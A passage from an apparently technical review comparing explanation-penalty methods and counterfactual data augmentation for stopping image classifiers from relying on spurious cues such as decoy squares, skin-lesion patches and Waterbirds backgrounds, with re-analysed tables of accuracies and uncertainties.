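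PGD-Ex can also miss the worst change, because following the slope uphill may lead to a minor peak. IBP-Ex doesn't search. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to calculate limits on the effect of any allowed change. If a masked pixel has a value of 0.5 and κ is 0.3, the program treats the pixel as the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8. A unit that doubles this pixel and subtracts an unmasked pixel of 0.4 then has a range from 0 to 1.2. The program carries such ranges through the network until it has a lowest and highest possible score for each class. It computes the loss from the lowest score for the correct class and the highest scores for the others. If the correct class still scores highest, no allowed change to the masked pixels can alter the prediction.

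These limits are always valid but can be much too wide. Suppose two units copy the pixel mentioned above and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the program treats the two ranges as independent and gets −0.6 to 0.6. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, though they also use it on skin lesions with a network of four convolutional and three fully connected layers. To keep training stable, they increase κ gradually from zero.

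A skin lesion experiment compared PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex on benign test images with a patch, before and after the patch was filled with its average colour. Filling the patch reduced the PGD-Ex network's accuracy from 99.0% to 62.2%, and the IBP-Ex network's from 98.5% to 81.6%. The smaller drop favours IBP-Ex, but the accuracies after filling had standard deviations of about 17 points over three runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

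Heo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train on altered images. For a simple regression model with one relevant feature and one cue, they show that changing the cue can alter the output by at most an amount proportional to a quantity they call coverage. Coverage is the largest distance from any possible cue value to the nearest value at which training has made the loss small, so lower is better. In decoy MNIST, copies of the images with new shades of the square would expose the staircase-shaped response that RRR can miss. The proof uses a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, so it supports the idea for neural networks but doesn't guarantee it.

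### Altering the background or removing the object

A photograph's background is harder to replace convincingly than a coloured patch. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), Chang, Adam and Goldenberg used masks of the object to make two kinds of altered image. Their "factual" images keep the object and its label but change the background, which is counterfactual augmentation in the sense used so far. Their "counterfactual" images keep the background and remove the object, so the original label no longer applies.

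The images without an object need a different loss because they have no correct class. The loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the original label. If a network predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 0.9 for an image of an empty lake, the loss is 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11.

Waterbirds has only two classes, so "not a waterbird" means "landbird". Each background therefore appears twice, with the bird under the true label and without it under the opposite label. A network that looks only at the background can do no better than guess, however skewed the original data were. Chang and colleagues also tried training the network to give every class the same probability when the object was removed, but this did little to reduce its reliance on backgrounds.

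They tested several ways of filling the altered region, and these differ in how much of the cue they leave:

- Random fill overwrites the region with a mixture of smooth and fine-grained noise.
- Shuffling moves the region's pixels to random positions. This destroys shapes but keeps every colour, so a shuffled lake is still mostly blue and can still suggest a waterbird.
- Background exchange, which they call Mixed-Rand, uses the background of an image from another class. This is a cue swap.
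- FGSM makes a single step in the direction that most increases the loss, a simpler relative of PGD-Ex.

The experiments removed objects from images by filling the hole with grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiles cut from the surrounding background, or a plausible scene painted by a generative network. The painted scenes gave the largest gain of any single method on Waterbirds.

If the program uses an accurate mask to cut out a bird, the hole still has the shape of a bird. The network could recognise the bird from the hole, even though the image is supposed to contain only background. On a set of ImageNet photographs, Chang and colleagues therefore removed the whole rectangle around the object. The decoy squares do not have this problem because they have the same shape in every class.

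### Counterfactuals that take a new label

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, use no masks and deliberately give their altered images a label that may be wrong. They start with an ordinary trained classifier, choose a target class for each image, and look for a nearby image that the classifier assigns to that class. The program minimises

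> squared size of the change + γ × loss for the target class − τ × density of the target class + β × number of changed values

The density term measures how typical the altered image is of the target class, which makes the counterfactual "plausible". The last term favours changing few pixel values. A new classifier is then trained only on the altered images, each labelled with its target class, and tested on normal images with their true labels.

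The paper attributes the method's success to random targets, which break the link between the original contents of an image and its new label. A picture of a waterbird on a lake is as likely to be labeled "landbird" as "waterbird", so neither the original bird nor the lake helps predict the label. The network has to learn from the changes to the image, which contain features of the target class. It is unclear, however, whether the targets are actually random, because the paper defines the target as a class other than the true one. With two classes, that would reverse every label, and the background would contradict the label in 95% of the Waterbirds training images.

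In the 2025 tests on Waterbirds, with a pretrained ResNet-50 and the usual four groups of bird and background, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% with ordinary training to 76.1%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.5%. Three other ways of changing the images, which had no density term, gave worst-group accuracies between 56.6% and 63.0%, all below ordinary training. Plausibility may therefore be important, but the method also limited the number of changed values, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. On a second dataset, of big dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors, Sadiku and colleagues do not claim an improvement over ordinary training. They also did not test any method that uses masks, so we can't tell whether their images work better than an explanation penalty or a simple cue swap.

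Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the subject of *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), also generates images that change a classifier's prediction, but a teacher checks each one. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version in which an image keeps its original label if the feature that determines the class is unchanged, and otherwise the program discards it.

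## Which approach wins when a small grey square marks the digit?

On the decoy digits, the best penalties and counterfactual augmentation perform equally well, and each restores all the accuracy lost because of the grey square. On the decoy clothes, a harder task, RRR does slightly better than augmentation, which does much better than RRR-G and CDEP.

These results come from the 2022 experiment by Friedrich and colleagues. They trained the same small network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, under each method for 50 passes through the data. All 60,000 training images had a correct mask. For augmentation, they added one copy of every image with random values in place of the square. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 test images whose squares have random shades, as an average over five runs with the standard deviation:

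| Training method | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | Lost accuracy recovered on DecoyFMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squares in any image | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 0.5 | – |
| Ordinary training | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 2.5 | 0% |
| RRR | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 101% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.8 | 95% |
| RBR | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.8 | 95% |
| RRR-G | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 4.0 | 66% |
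| CDEP | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 3.5 | 60% |
| HINT | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 58.2 ± 2.3 | 0% |

The last column divides each method's gain over ordinary training by the 30.8 points that the squares cost.

### Which differences are larger than the noise?

The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. The average of five runs has a smaller uncertainty, about the standard deviation divided by √5. On DecoyFMNIST, that is 0.18 points for RRR and 0.36 for augmentation. The uncertainty of the gap between the two averages is the square root of 0.18² + 0.36², or 0.4 points. With only five runs per method, a gap should be at least about two and a half times its uncertainty to be relied on. The gap here is 1.7 points, more than four times its uncertainty.

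The same calculation for every method gives these leads over augmentation, in percentage points:

| Method | Lead on DecoyMNIST | Lead on DecoyFMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | −0.1 ± 0.1 | +1.7 ± 0.4 |
| RBR | +0.2 ± 0.1 | −0.1 ± 0.5 |
| RRR-G | −1.5 ± 0.3 | −9.1 ± 1.8 |
| CDEP | −1.8 ± 0.3 | −11.0 ± 1.6 |
| HINT | −2.3 ± 0.2 | −29.5 ± 1.1 |

On the digits, neither RRR nor RBR differs reliably from augmentation, while RRR-G, CDEP and HINT are slightly but reliably worse. On the clothes, RRR reliably beats augmentation, RBR ties with it, and the other three do much worse. The data show no reliable difference between RRR-G and CDEP on either dataset.

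RBR beats RRR by 0.3 points on the digits, more than the variation between runs would explain. But RRR leads by 1.8 points on the clothing images, so the digit result is no reason to prefer RBR in general.

### Why the digits cannot separate the best methods

With no squares, the network misclassifies about 120 of the 10,000 test digits. With the squares and one of the three best repairs, it misclassifies between 90 and 120. All three repairs therefore recover the accuracy that the cue took away. A repair can recover no more than that, so RBR's extra 0.3 points must have another source, possibly that penalising slopes makes the network's response smoother. Ross and colleagues note that a smoother response can improve accuracy on new images even without a cue.

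A network can also score near this ceiling while still using the square to some extent, because accuracy changes only when the square changes the answer. Suppose the strokes of a 7 put its score 5 units above the score for 3, and a misleading square adds 1 unit to the score for 3. The network still answers 7. But if the score for "shirt" is only half a unit above the score for "coat", a square that adds 1 unit to "coat" causes an error. Such narrow leads are probably much more common among the clothes, since the network gets 10.9% of them wrong even without squares, compared with 1.2% of the digits.

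The difference also appears with ordinary training. As a rough model, suppose the network classifies some test images by the square alone, getting one in ten of those right, and classifies the rest by the object. The accuracies in the table would then mean that it uses the square for about 22% of the digits and 39% of the clothes. A real network combines both kinds of evidence, so these shares only indicate how much stronger the square's effect is on the clothes.

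### On the clothes, the choice of explanation matters more

On DecoyFMNIST, the best penalty scores 12.7 points higher than CDEP but only 1.7 points higher than augmentation. Replacing RRR with augmentation would therefore lower the score much less than replacing it with another penalty such as RRR-G, even though RRR-G uses the same masks as RRR and almost the same formula. The two penalties differ mainly in the explanation they penalise.

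Ordinary training reaches 99.5% accuracy on the training images and RRR 98.7%, but RRR-G reaches only 90.2% and CDEP 89.8%. These two penalties apparently made it harder to learn the clothes themselves, which may help explain why they do worse. For RRR-G, this fits its coarse heatmap, since a penalty on the corner also discourages the model from using nearby parts of the garment.

Some of the loss probably also comes from the network still using the square. RRR-G's accuracy falls by 11.6 points between the training and test images, and a network that fits its training data this loosely would normally lose less on new images of the same kind. The published figures do not show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

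The explanation maps themselves are an uneven guide to these results. On the clothes, Grad-CAM puts RRR-G far ahead, with 4.6% of the masked pixels active compared with 24.2% for RRR, although RRR's accuracy is almost 11 points higher. LIME, which no penalty here trains on, gives a ranking much closer to the accuracies:

| Training method | Masked pixels active in LIME | Test accuracy on DecoyFMNIST |
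|---|---|---|
| RRR | 27.4% | 89.4% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 31.1% | 87.7% |
| RBR | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| RRR-G | 38.1% | 78.6% |
| CDEP | 40.2% | 76.7% |
| HINT | 51.4% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 58.3% |

LIME measures the effect of larger changes to the input than a gradient does, which may be why it agrees better with a test that changes the square's shade. But some neighbouring LIME scores are too close to rank reliably. CDEP's LIME score, for example, varies by 6.5 points from run to run.

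### Was the comparison fair to augmentation?

The penalties had an advantage in tuning. For each one, Friedrich and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.01 and 1,000,000 and kept the value with the highest test accuracy. Augmentation has no λ, so it could not benefit from this search.

Choosing λ on the test set helps a method in two ways, the first of which is luck. If several values of λ are equally good, the one with the highest score probably had lucky runs. Suppose the search covered the nine powers of ten in that range, all nine were equally good, and the reported scores came from the same runs. The winner's score would be too high by about one and a half times the uncertainty of a five-run average. For RRR on the clothes, that is about 0.3 points, too little to explain a lead of 1.7. For RRR-G and CDEP it would be between 2 and 3 points, so correcting for luck would put them even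 further behind augmentation.

The second advantage is knowing which λ stops the network from using the square, which a developer usually doesn't. The test images show this, but images with the original squares cannot. On the confounded training images, ordinary training scores 99.5% and RRR scores 98.7%. A developer who compared methods on held-back images of the same kind would probably see a similar difference and conclude that the penalty does harm. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners may have no unconfounded test set to tune on.

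RRR's λ can be chosen without such a set. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the prediction loss and the explanation loss are about equally large. In their experiments, test accuracy was also highest at this point, and a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference. Friedrich and colleagues likewise found RRR the least sensitive to λ of the penalties they tested. RRR's result would therefore probably hold if λ were chosen more fairly, but the results for the other penalties might not.

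CDEP's best λ on both datasets was 1,000,000, the highest value in the search range, so a higher one might have worked better. HINT's best λ was 1,000 on the digits but only 0.1 on the clothes, where its accuracy was the same as ordinary training. Probably no value in the range made HINT useful on the clothes, and the search selected one that had almost no effect.

Augmentation also lets a developer choose how many copies to make and what to put in place of the square, but the experiment fixed both settings. Teso and Kersting had already varied the number of copies in their 2018 test on decoy clothes. With one copy per image, augmentation reached 82%, below the RRR penalty's 85%, but with more copies it overtook the penalty.

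This fits the calculation in the previous section, where more copies left less to gain from using the square. It also suggests that RRR's narrow lead in 2022 may depend on making only one copy of each image. Testing three or five copies on the convolutional network would settle this, ideally with the fill and λ chosen by the same rule.

Augmentation had the advantage of more training, because doubling the training set also doubled the number of weight updates in 50 passes, from about 11,750 to 23,450. But more training alone does not explain the gain, which depended on overwriting the square. When the copies kept the original square and had random values in an unrelated block instead, accuracy changed by only +0.3 points on the digits and −1.2 on the clothes.

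*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) similarly distinguishes common augmentation methods from counterfactual ones. Common methods such as CutOut, which blanks out random patches, do not depend on what a particular model has learned, while counterfactual methods change the features that the model relies on.

### Earlier results and their different baselines

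In the original 2017 experiment, Ross and colleagues tested the penalty alone. With RRR and a mask for every training image, the accuracy of their fully connected network rose from 55% back to 96%, the level it had reached on plain MNIST.

"Right for the Right Reasons" also recovered this accuracy without human masks, using a method called find-another-explanation. The method first trains an ordinary network and finds the pixels in each training image to which its output is most sensitive. It then trains a second network with the RRR penalty, using those pixels as the mask. One round was enough on decoy MNIST because the first network relied so heavily on the square that its most sensitive pixels revealed it. Further rounds penalised the pixels that the later networks used, and by the last round some networks had returned to the squares. The method produces several candidate networks, and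 a person who knows the subject still has to decide which one uses the right evidence.

In 2020, Rieger and colleagues compared three penalties using a standard small convolutional network and thirty runs. Ordinary training scored 60.1 ± 5.1%, CDEP 97.2 ± 0.8% and RRR 99.0 ± 1.0%. The third penalty, expected gradients, scored 97.8 ± 0.2%. It averages slopes over many points between the image and other images from the dataset. They describe the methods as roughly equal, but if the ± figures are standard deviations, thirty runs are enough to show that RRR's 1.8-point lead over CDEP, their own method, is real.

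The researchers chose λ on a validation set, which avoids reusing the test images but helps only if the grey square no longer predicts the label in that set. They did not test augmentation, which they regard as often too expensive or difficult to construct. That objection is weak here, because a program can easily overwrite a 4×4 square with random numbers.

Ordinary training gives very different scores in these studies:

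| Study | Images and network | No squares | Ordinary training | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, 2017 | Digits, fully connected | 96% | 55% | about 96% |
| Rieger and colleagues, 2020 | Digits, convolutional | – | 60.1% | 99.0% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, 2022 | Digits, convolutional | 98.8% | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Teso and Kersting, 2018 | Clothes, fully connected | – | 48% | 85% |
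| Friedrich and colleagues, 2022 | Clothes, convolutional | 89.1% | 58.3% | 89.4% |

Architecture is one likely reason. A convolutional network applies the same filters all over the image, which makes strokes and outlines easier to learn, so it can rely more on them when the square is misleading. But results from two of the studies that used convolutional networks on the digits differ by 19 points, far more than the variation between runs. Their networks and training settings differed, and "random shade" can mean one of the ten training shades or any grey level. No experiment has varied these details one at a time in a way that would explain the gap.

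The design of the decoy also matters. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version with a square in all four corners of every image, so the cue never moves. Accuracy fell from 98.7% without squares to 72.5% with them. Fine-tuning with feedback on 189 training images brought it back to within 1.7 points of the original. A larger cue can lower the baseline much further. Ordinary training averaged 15.1% accuracy on the half-image version by Heo and colleagues.

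Because of these differences, a method's gain in points is hard to interpret by itself. RRR gained about 41 points in 2017 and 20 points in 2022, yet in both cases it recovered all the lost accuracy. Comparisons across papers should measure each method against the same network trained without squares, where the paper reports that score.

Different research groups got similar results for the penalties. RRR scored 99.0% in 2020 and 98.8% in 2022, and CDEP scored 97.2% and 97.1%. The evidence on augmentation is less independent, because Kersting is an author of both the 2018 and the 2022 comparisons. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) lists the same accuracies for the individual methods as the 2022 study, so it does not count as a replication.

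## Why do the skin-lesion studies disagree?

Three studies compared repairs on the ISIC images with coloured patches and reached different conclusions. Rieger and colleagues (2020) found that CDEP improved the classifier and RRR made it much worse. Friedrich and colleagues (2022) found that no method improved accuracy on images without patches. Heo and colleagues (2023) found that two forms of counterfactual augmentation did better on the worst group than either penalty.

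| | Rieger and colleagues, 2020 | Friedrich and colleagues, 2022 | Heo and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet, early layers frozen | VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet | Four convolutional and three fully connected layers, not pretrained |
| Runs | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Main measure | AUC and F1 | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| Penalties | RRR, CDEP | RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP | RRR, CDEP |
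| Augmentation | None | Region replacement | Region noise, PGD-Ex, IBP-Ex |

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures the studies use. Some comes from one badly tuned run of RRR, and some from differences too small for three runs to establish. None of the studies shows that the best penalty and the best form of augmentation differ reliably on this task.

### A small gain for CDEP and a poorly trained RRR

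AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. It depends only on how the network ranks the images, not on the threshold above which a score counts as "malignant". F1 does depend on the threshold. It is

> 2 × cancers found / (2 × cancers found + false alarms + missed cancers)

Rieger and colleagues gave both classes equal weight in the loss and obtained these results:

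| Training method | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The standard deviations are below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1. Each method was run three times, so the uncertainty of a difference between two methods is at most about 0.005 for AUC and 0.010 for F1. A difference should be about three times its uncertainty before anyone relies on it. On images without patches, CDEP's lead over ordinary training is at least that large on both measures.

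Leaving every patched image out of the training set (the second row) removes the cue without an explanation penalty, but also discards about half of the benign images. This raised AUC by 0.01 and F1 by 0.03 over ordinary training. CDEP scored another 0.01 higher in AUC and 0.02 higher in F1, but those differences could be chance.

The second row also roughly shows how much the patches hurt accuracy. Removing them from training gains little, which suggests that a pretrained VGG16 has little lost accuracy for any repair to recover. Some of CDEP's gain may come from something other than ignoring patches, since on decoy MNIST the method helped almost as much with a mask in the wrong place. Nobody has run that control on skin lesions.

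RRR's poor result probably reflects its training settings. The method needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to cut the batch size to 16. They also had to lower the learning rate to 0.00001, a thousandth of the rate they otherwise used, because higher rates made the loss break down. They could not search more widely for good settings, but still concluded that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features.

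Friedrich and colleagues later trained a network with RRR using the same architecture and batch size of 16, but a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. The network fitted every training image, and its score on images without patches was within 0.3 points of that of a network trained ordinarily. This suggests that the penalty itself does not necessarily harm performance.

### No gain in plain accuracy

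Friedrich and colleagues tested each network on two sets of images. Both contained the same malignant lesions, but the benign lesions had patches in one set and none in the other.

| Training method | Accuracy, benign images with patches | Accuracy, benign images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 0.5 |
| RRR | 94.2 ± 0.3 | 88.1 ± 0.4 |
| RRR-G | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 0.5 |
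| RBR | 94.5 ± 1.4 | 80.3 ± 5.6 |
| CDEP | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 87.9 ± 0.5 |
| HINT | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.5 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 92.6 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 0.5 |

Without patches, RRR, RRR-G, CDEP and HINT do not differ reliably from ordinary training, while RBR is clearly worse. Augmentation scores 0.9 points below ordinary training, a little under three times the uncertainty of 0.3. A gap of that size would normally suggest a real difference, but one borderline result among six comparisons is weak evidence that augmentation does harm.

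Plain accuracy can also hide large changes in the kinds of mistakes a network makes. If the test sets have the same proportions as the whole collection, about 19% of the images in each set are malignant, and a program that always answered "benign" would score 81%. If every network also classified all the patched benign images correctly, the scores in the first column would mean that ordinary training found 63% of the cancers, RRR 70% and RBR 71%. Accuracy on benign lesions without patches would be 94% for ordinary training, 92% for RRR and 82% for RBR.

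These figures are only possible values, because they depend heavily on the assumption. If a network got 1% of the patched benign images wrong, its share of cancers found would have to be about four points higher to give the same total. But the figures show that two networks with almost the same accuracy, such as 88.4% and 88.1%, could differ by several points in the share of cancers they find. That difference would matter to a clinic, and it can't be calculated from the published accuracies.

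### Which worst-group gains exceed the noise?

Heo and colleagues report accuracy for each group, which makes their results the most informative of the three. They calculate worst-group accuracy by taking the lowest of the three group accuracies in each run and averaging these minimums over the runs.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Lead over ordinary training, with its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
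| Ordinary training | 55.9 ± 2.3 | – |
| RRR | 60.2 ± 7.4 | +4.3 ± 4.5 |
| CDEP | 60.9 ± 3.0 | +5.0 ± 2.2 |
| Region noise (Avg-Ex) | 55.2 ± 6.6 | −0.7 ± 4.0 |
| PGD-Ex | 64.4 ± 4.3 | +8.5 ± 2.8 |
| IBP-Ex | 64.2 ± 1.2 | +8.3 ± 1.5 |

Only IBP-Ex has a lead well beyond the noise. PGD-Ex is on the borderline, and the gains from RRR and CDEP could be chance.

The differences between the two approaches are even less certain. PGD-Ex leads RRR by 4.2 ± 4.9 points and CDEP by 3.5 ± 3.0, while IBP-Ex leads CDEP by 3.3 ± 1.9. Three runs are too few to show that augmentation beats the penalties here.

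Heo and colleagues attribute the disagreement over CDEP to the different measures and to the pretrained network that Rieger and colleagues used. They also write that CDEP failed to surpass RRR on the skin lesions, although CDEP is 0.7 points ahead in their table. The results are too noisy for that difference to be meaningful.

The published average accuracies are also hard to compare because they seem to be calculated in two ways. For ordinary training, RRR, region noise and PGD-Ex, the average matches the mean of the three groups. For CDEP and IBP-Ex, it is close to the mean of the two classes, which gives the patched benign images less weight. Using the mean of the three groups throughout would raise CDEP from 73.4% to 77.7% and IBP-Ex from 75.1% to 78.2%. Ordinary training would stay at 77.3%, so neither method would appear to reduce average accuracy.

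### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

The accuracy for each group shows where the worst-group gains came from. The last two columns below convert the same results into the measures of the other two studies, using the class counts of the whole collection and assuming that half of the benign images have patches.

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Malignant | Accuracy, no patches | F1, no patches |
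|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 | 79.6 | 60.4 | 0.43 |
| RRR | 67.1 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 0.42 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 0.44 |
| Region noise (Avg-Ex) | 62.3 | 71.0 | 64.0 | 0.43 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 71.7 | 66.6 | 0.45 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 0.45 |

Compared with ordinary training, every repair method classified more unpatched benign lesions correctly and fewer malignant ones. With CDEP, for example, there were 16 fewer false alarms per 100 unpatched benign lesions and 17 more missed cancers per 100 malignant ones. The average of the two accuracies hardly changed, at 67.8% for ordinary training and between 65.2% and 68.6% for the repair methods.

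The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the measure. CDEP has the highest plain accuracy, almost ten points above ordinary training, because most of the images are benign. PGD-Ex has the highest worst-group accuracy because its accuracy is fairly high on both groups. All the methods have nearly equal F1 scores.

Changing the threshold would produce the same pattern. Raising the score required to classify a lesion as malignant would lead to fewer false alarms and more missed cancers, even if the network had learned nothing new about lesions. If the ordinary network's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold until both accuracies were equal would give about 69% for each, better than the worst-group score of any method in the table. Choosing the threshold would require some unpatched images, but no masks or retraining.

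We should expect this pattern because a network that relies on patches moves its score towards "malignant" when an image has no patch. In a test set without patches, this happens to every image, so the scores all shift by roughly the same amount and their order stays much the same. Removing the network's reliance on patches mainly removes this shift. A uniform shift doesn't affect AUC, but it can change accuracy, F1 and worst-group accuracy.

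Patches can also harm a network indirectly, because a network that relies on them may learn less about the lesions themselves, which would lower the AUC. In the experiment by Rieger and colleagues, leaving out the patched images raised the AUC by only 0.01, so the indirect harm to a pretrained network seems small. It might be greater for the small network, which has to learn from scratch what a lesion looks like, but Heo and colleagues do not report AUC.

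The smaller gap between unpatched benign lesions and malignant ones has been interpreted as a sign that a network depends less on patches, but a new threshold would also narrow that gap. Experimenters could distinguish between the two explanations by reporting the AUC on images without patches, or by comparing the methods at thresholds where each detects the same share of cancers.

### Are the patched images easier anyway?

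All three studies found that networks classify benign images with patches very accurately. Friedrich and colleagues take the higher accuracy on those images as evidence that their repaired networks still use the patch to some extent. Heo and colleagues suggest that the patched images may be easy to classify even for a network that ignores the patch, because they consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. If so, the higher accuracy does not show that the repaired networks still use the patch.

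The 2020 results support this suggestion. One of the networks trained by Rieger and colleagues saw no patched images, apart from any that the colour rule had missed, so it had almost no chance to learn that a patch means "benign". Its AUC was 0.88 on test images without patches and 0.93 on all of them. Since about half of the benign images have patches, 0.93 is roughly the average of the AUC for unpatched benign images and the AUC for patched ones. The latter must then be about 0.98:

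> 2 × 0.93 − 0.88 = 0.98

This network gave a malignant lesion a higher cancer score than a patched benign lesion about 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinarily trained network. Most of the advantage of the patched images therefore does not seem to depend on a learned link between patches and labels. But an unfamiliar bright object could also happen to lower a network's cancer score, so the calculation does not prove that the lesions themselves are easier to classify.

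The patch-removal test by Heo and colleagues suggests, by contrast, that the networks relied on the patches. Filling the patches on benign images with an average colour cut the accuracy of PGD-Ex from 99.0% to 62.2% and that of IBP-Ex from 98.5% to 81.6%. If the images were easy for other reasons, the networks should have kept most of their accuracy. Instead, PGD-Ex fell to nearly the 65.4% it scored on benign images that never had a patch.

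This suggests that a network can still rely heavily on patches after augmentation. But the scores varied so much between the three runs that the size of the drop is very uncertain. The fill may also have left a smooth, unnatural area that the networks mistook for something else. The test did not include ordinary training, RRR or CDEP, so it can't show whether augmentation reduced the reliance on patches or how it compares with a penalty.

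The two results may differ because the networks differ. A pretrained VGG16 can recognise many shapes and textures before it is trained on lesions, while a small network without pretraining may depend more on a bright patch. Running the removal test on both networks would help explain the conflict.

### Cleaner maps without better accuracy

Since accuracy did not improve, Friedrich and colleagues looked for an effect in the explanations. They used their wrong-reason score, the percentage of masked pixels where the explanation exceeds a threshold such as the average. Before applying the threshold, they set the explanation's negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to between 0 and 1. The published scores are averages over the test images that contain a patch.

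| Training method | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Accuracy, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 | 88.4 |
| RBR | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 | 87.7 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 | 87.5 |

RRR-G reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9%, but its accuracy was exactly the same as with ordinary training. Friedrich and colleagues regard such reductions as proof that the methods work even when accuracy does not change.

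The drop in LIME from 63.6% to 34.7% is more persuasive because RRR-G trains on Grad-CAM but not on LIME. The network probably came to rely less on the patches. Its accuracy could still stay the same if the patches had barely lowered it, as the 2020 results suggest.

Accuracy could also have stayed the same because the network switched to another cue. In one example from Friedrich and colleagues, the Grad-CAM map of an RRR network highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. HINT's maps highlighted the lesion more reliably, but its accuracy was no higher.

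Rulers may matter even more than patches. By the rough count of Rieger and colleagues, about 23% of lesions beside a ruler are malignant, compared with 19% of lesions without a patch. A ruler is therefore at least as strong a sign of cancer as a missing patch.

Augmentation barely changed the explanation maps on the skin lesions. The LIME score fell by 2 points, compared with more than 26 on the decoy clothes, and the Grad-CAM score rose slightly. This is expected, because the augmented copies never show a patch beside a malignant lesion.

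The wrong-reason score lacks a baseline from outside the mask. If an input-gradient map were pure noise, normally distributed around zero, about 34.5% of all pixels would exceed the average after negative values were set to zero. Ordinary training scored 33.2%, so on this measure the patches got no more attention than they would in a map of random noise. The score also ignores how far a pixel exceeds the average, so a strong response at the edge of a patch could count for less than a faint response all over it. Comparing the scores with the share of unmasked pixels above the average would make them easier to interpret.

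### Tests that put patches on malignant lesions

Pasting patches onto malignant images would fill the collection's only empty group, so a test could count the cancers a model misses because of a patch. It would also avoid the threshold problem, because the experimenter could compare the same lesion with and without a patch.

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) includes a test of this kind, which compares ordinary training with RRR, CDEP and ClArC, a method that corrects the network's internal representation of an unwanted feature. The researchers fine-tuned only the last fully connected layers, for ten passes through the data. For the test, they cut real artefacts such as plasters out of some images and inserted them into all the others, including those of malignant lesions. They also ran a version with an artificial artefact.

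RRR gave the most consistent results, lowering the relevance of the artefacts and improving performance on the altered test images. This contradicts the 2020 finding that RRR harms a skin-lesion classifier, and makes poor training settings an even more likely explanation. The researchers warn that a pasted artefact may cover part of the lesion, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the network relies on the artefact. Pasting a patch of plain skin in the same place would control for this. The comparison did not include counterfactual augmentation.

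More recent studies paste artefacts into images to examine classifiers rather than to compare repairs. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) add real coloured patches to melanoma images to see how much biased and unbiased classifiers rely on them. Their general method changes one property of an image in small steps and averages the size of the resulting changes in the network's output. An average of 0.01 means the output moves by one percentage point per step. They then shuffle the order of the steps 10,000 times to check whether chance alone could produce an average that large. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it could test a network trained with a penalty without relying on the explanation that the penalty used.

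*ICON decomposition* (2026) instead added the confounder to the training data. It first removed the 795 images in the ISIC 2019 collection that already showed the edge of a microscope lens, which left 24,536. It then inserted an artificial lens edge into a chosen percentage of the melanoma training images. Here the artefact indicates cancer, whereas a patch indicates a benign lesion. How much the networks relied on the lens edge depended on the percentage chosen.

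Because the program inserts the artefact, it can also output an exact mask of the artefact's pixels and produce test images of every class with and without the artefact. Comparing RRR, RRR-G and cue swaps on such data would avoid most of the problems that make the three main studies hard to reconcile.

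## Which approach wins on Waterbirds-style data?

On Waterbirds, the best augmentations beat an input-gradient penalty by a wide margin, but only one of the four studies in this section tested both. Chang and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. Accuracy was 76.1% with ordinary training, 77.6% with the penalty and 85.6% with the best single augmentation. Other augmentations did worse than ordinary training. The other three studies compare penalties with ordinary training or with each other, so they don't show whether augmentation would gain more.

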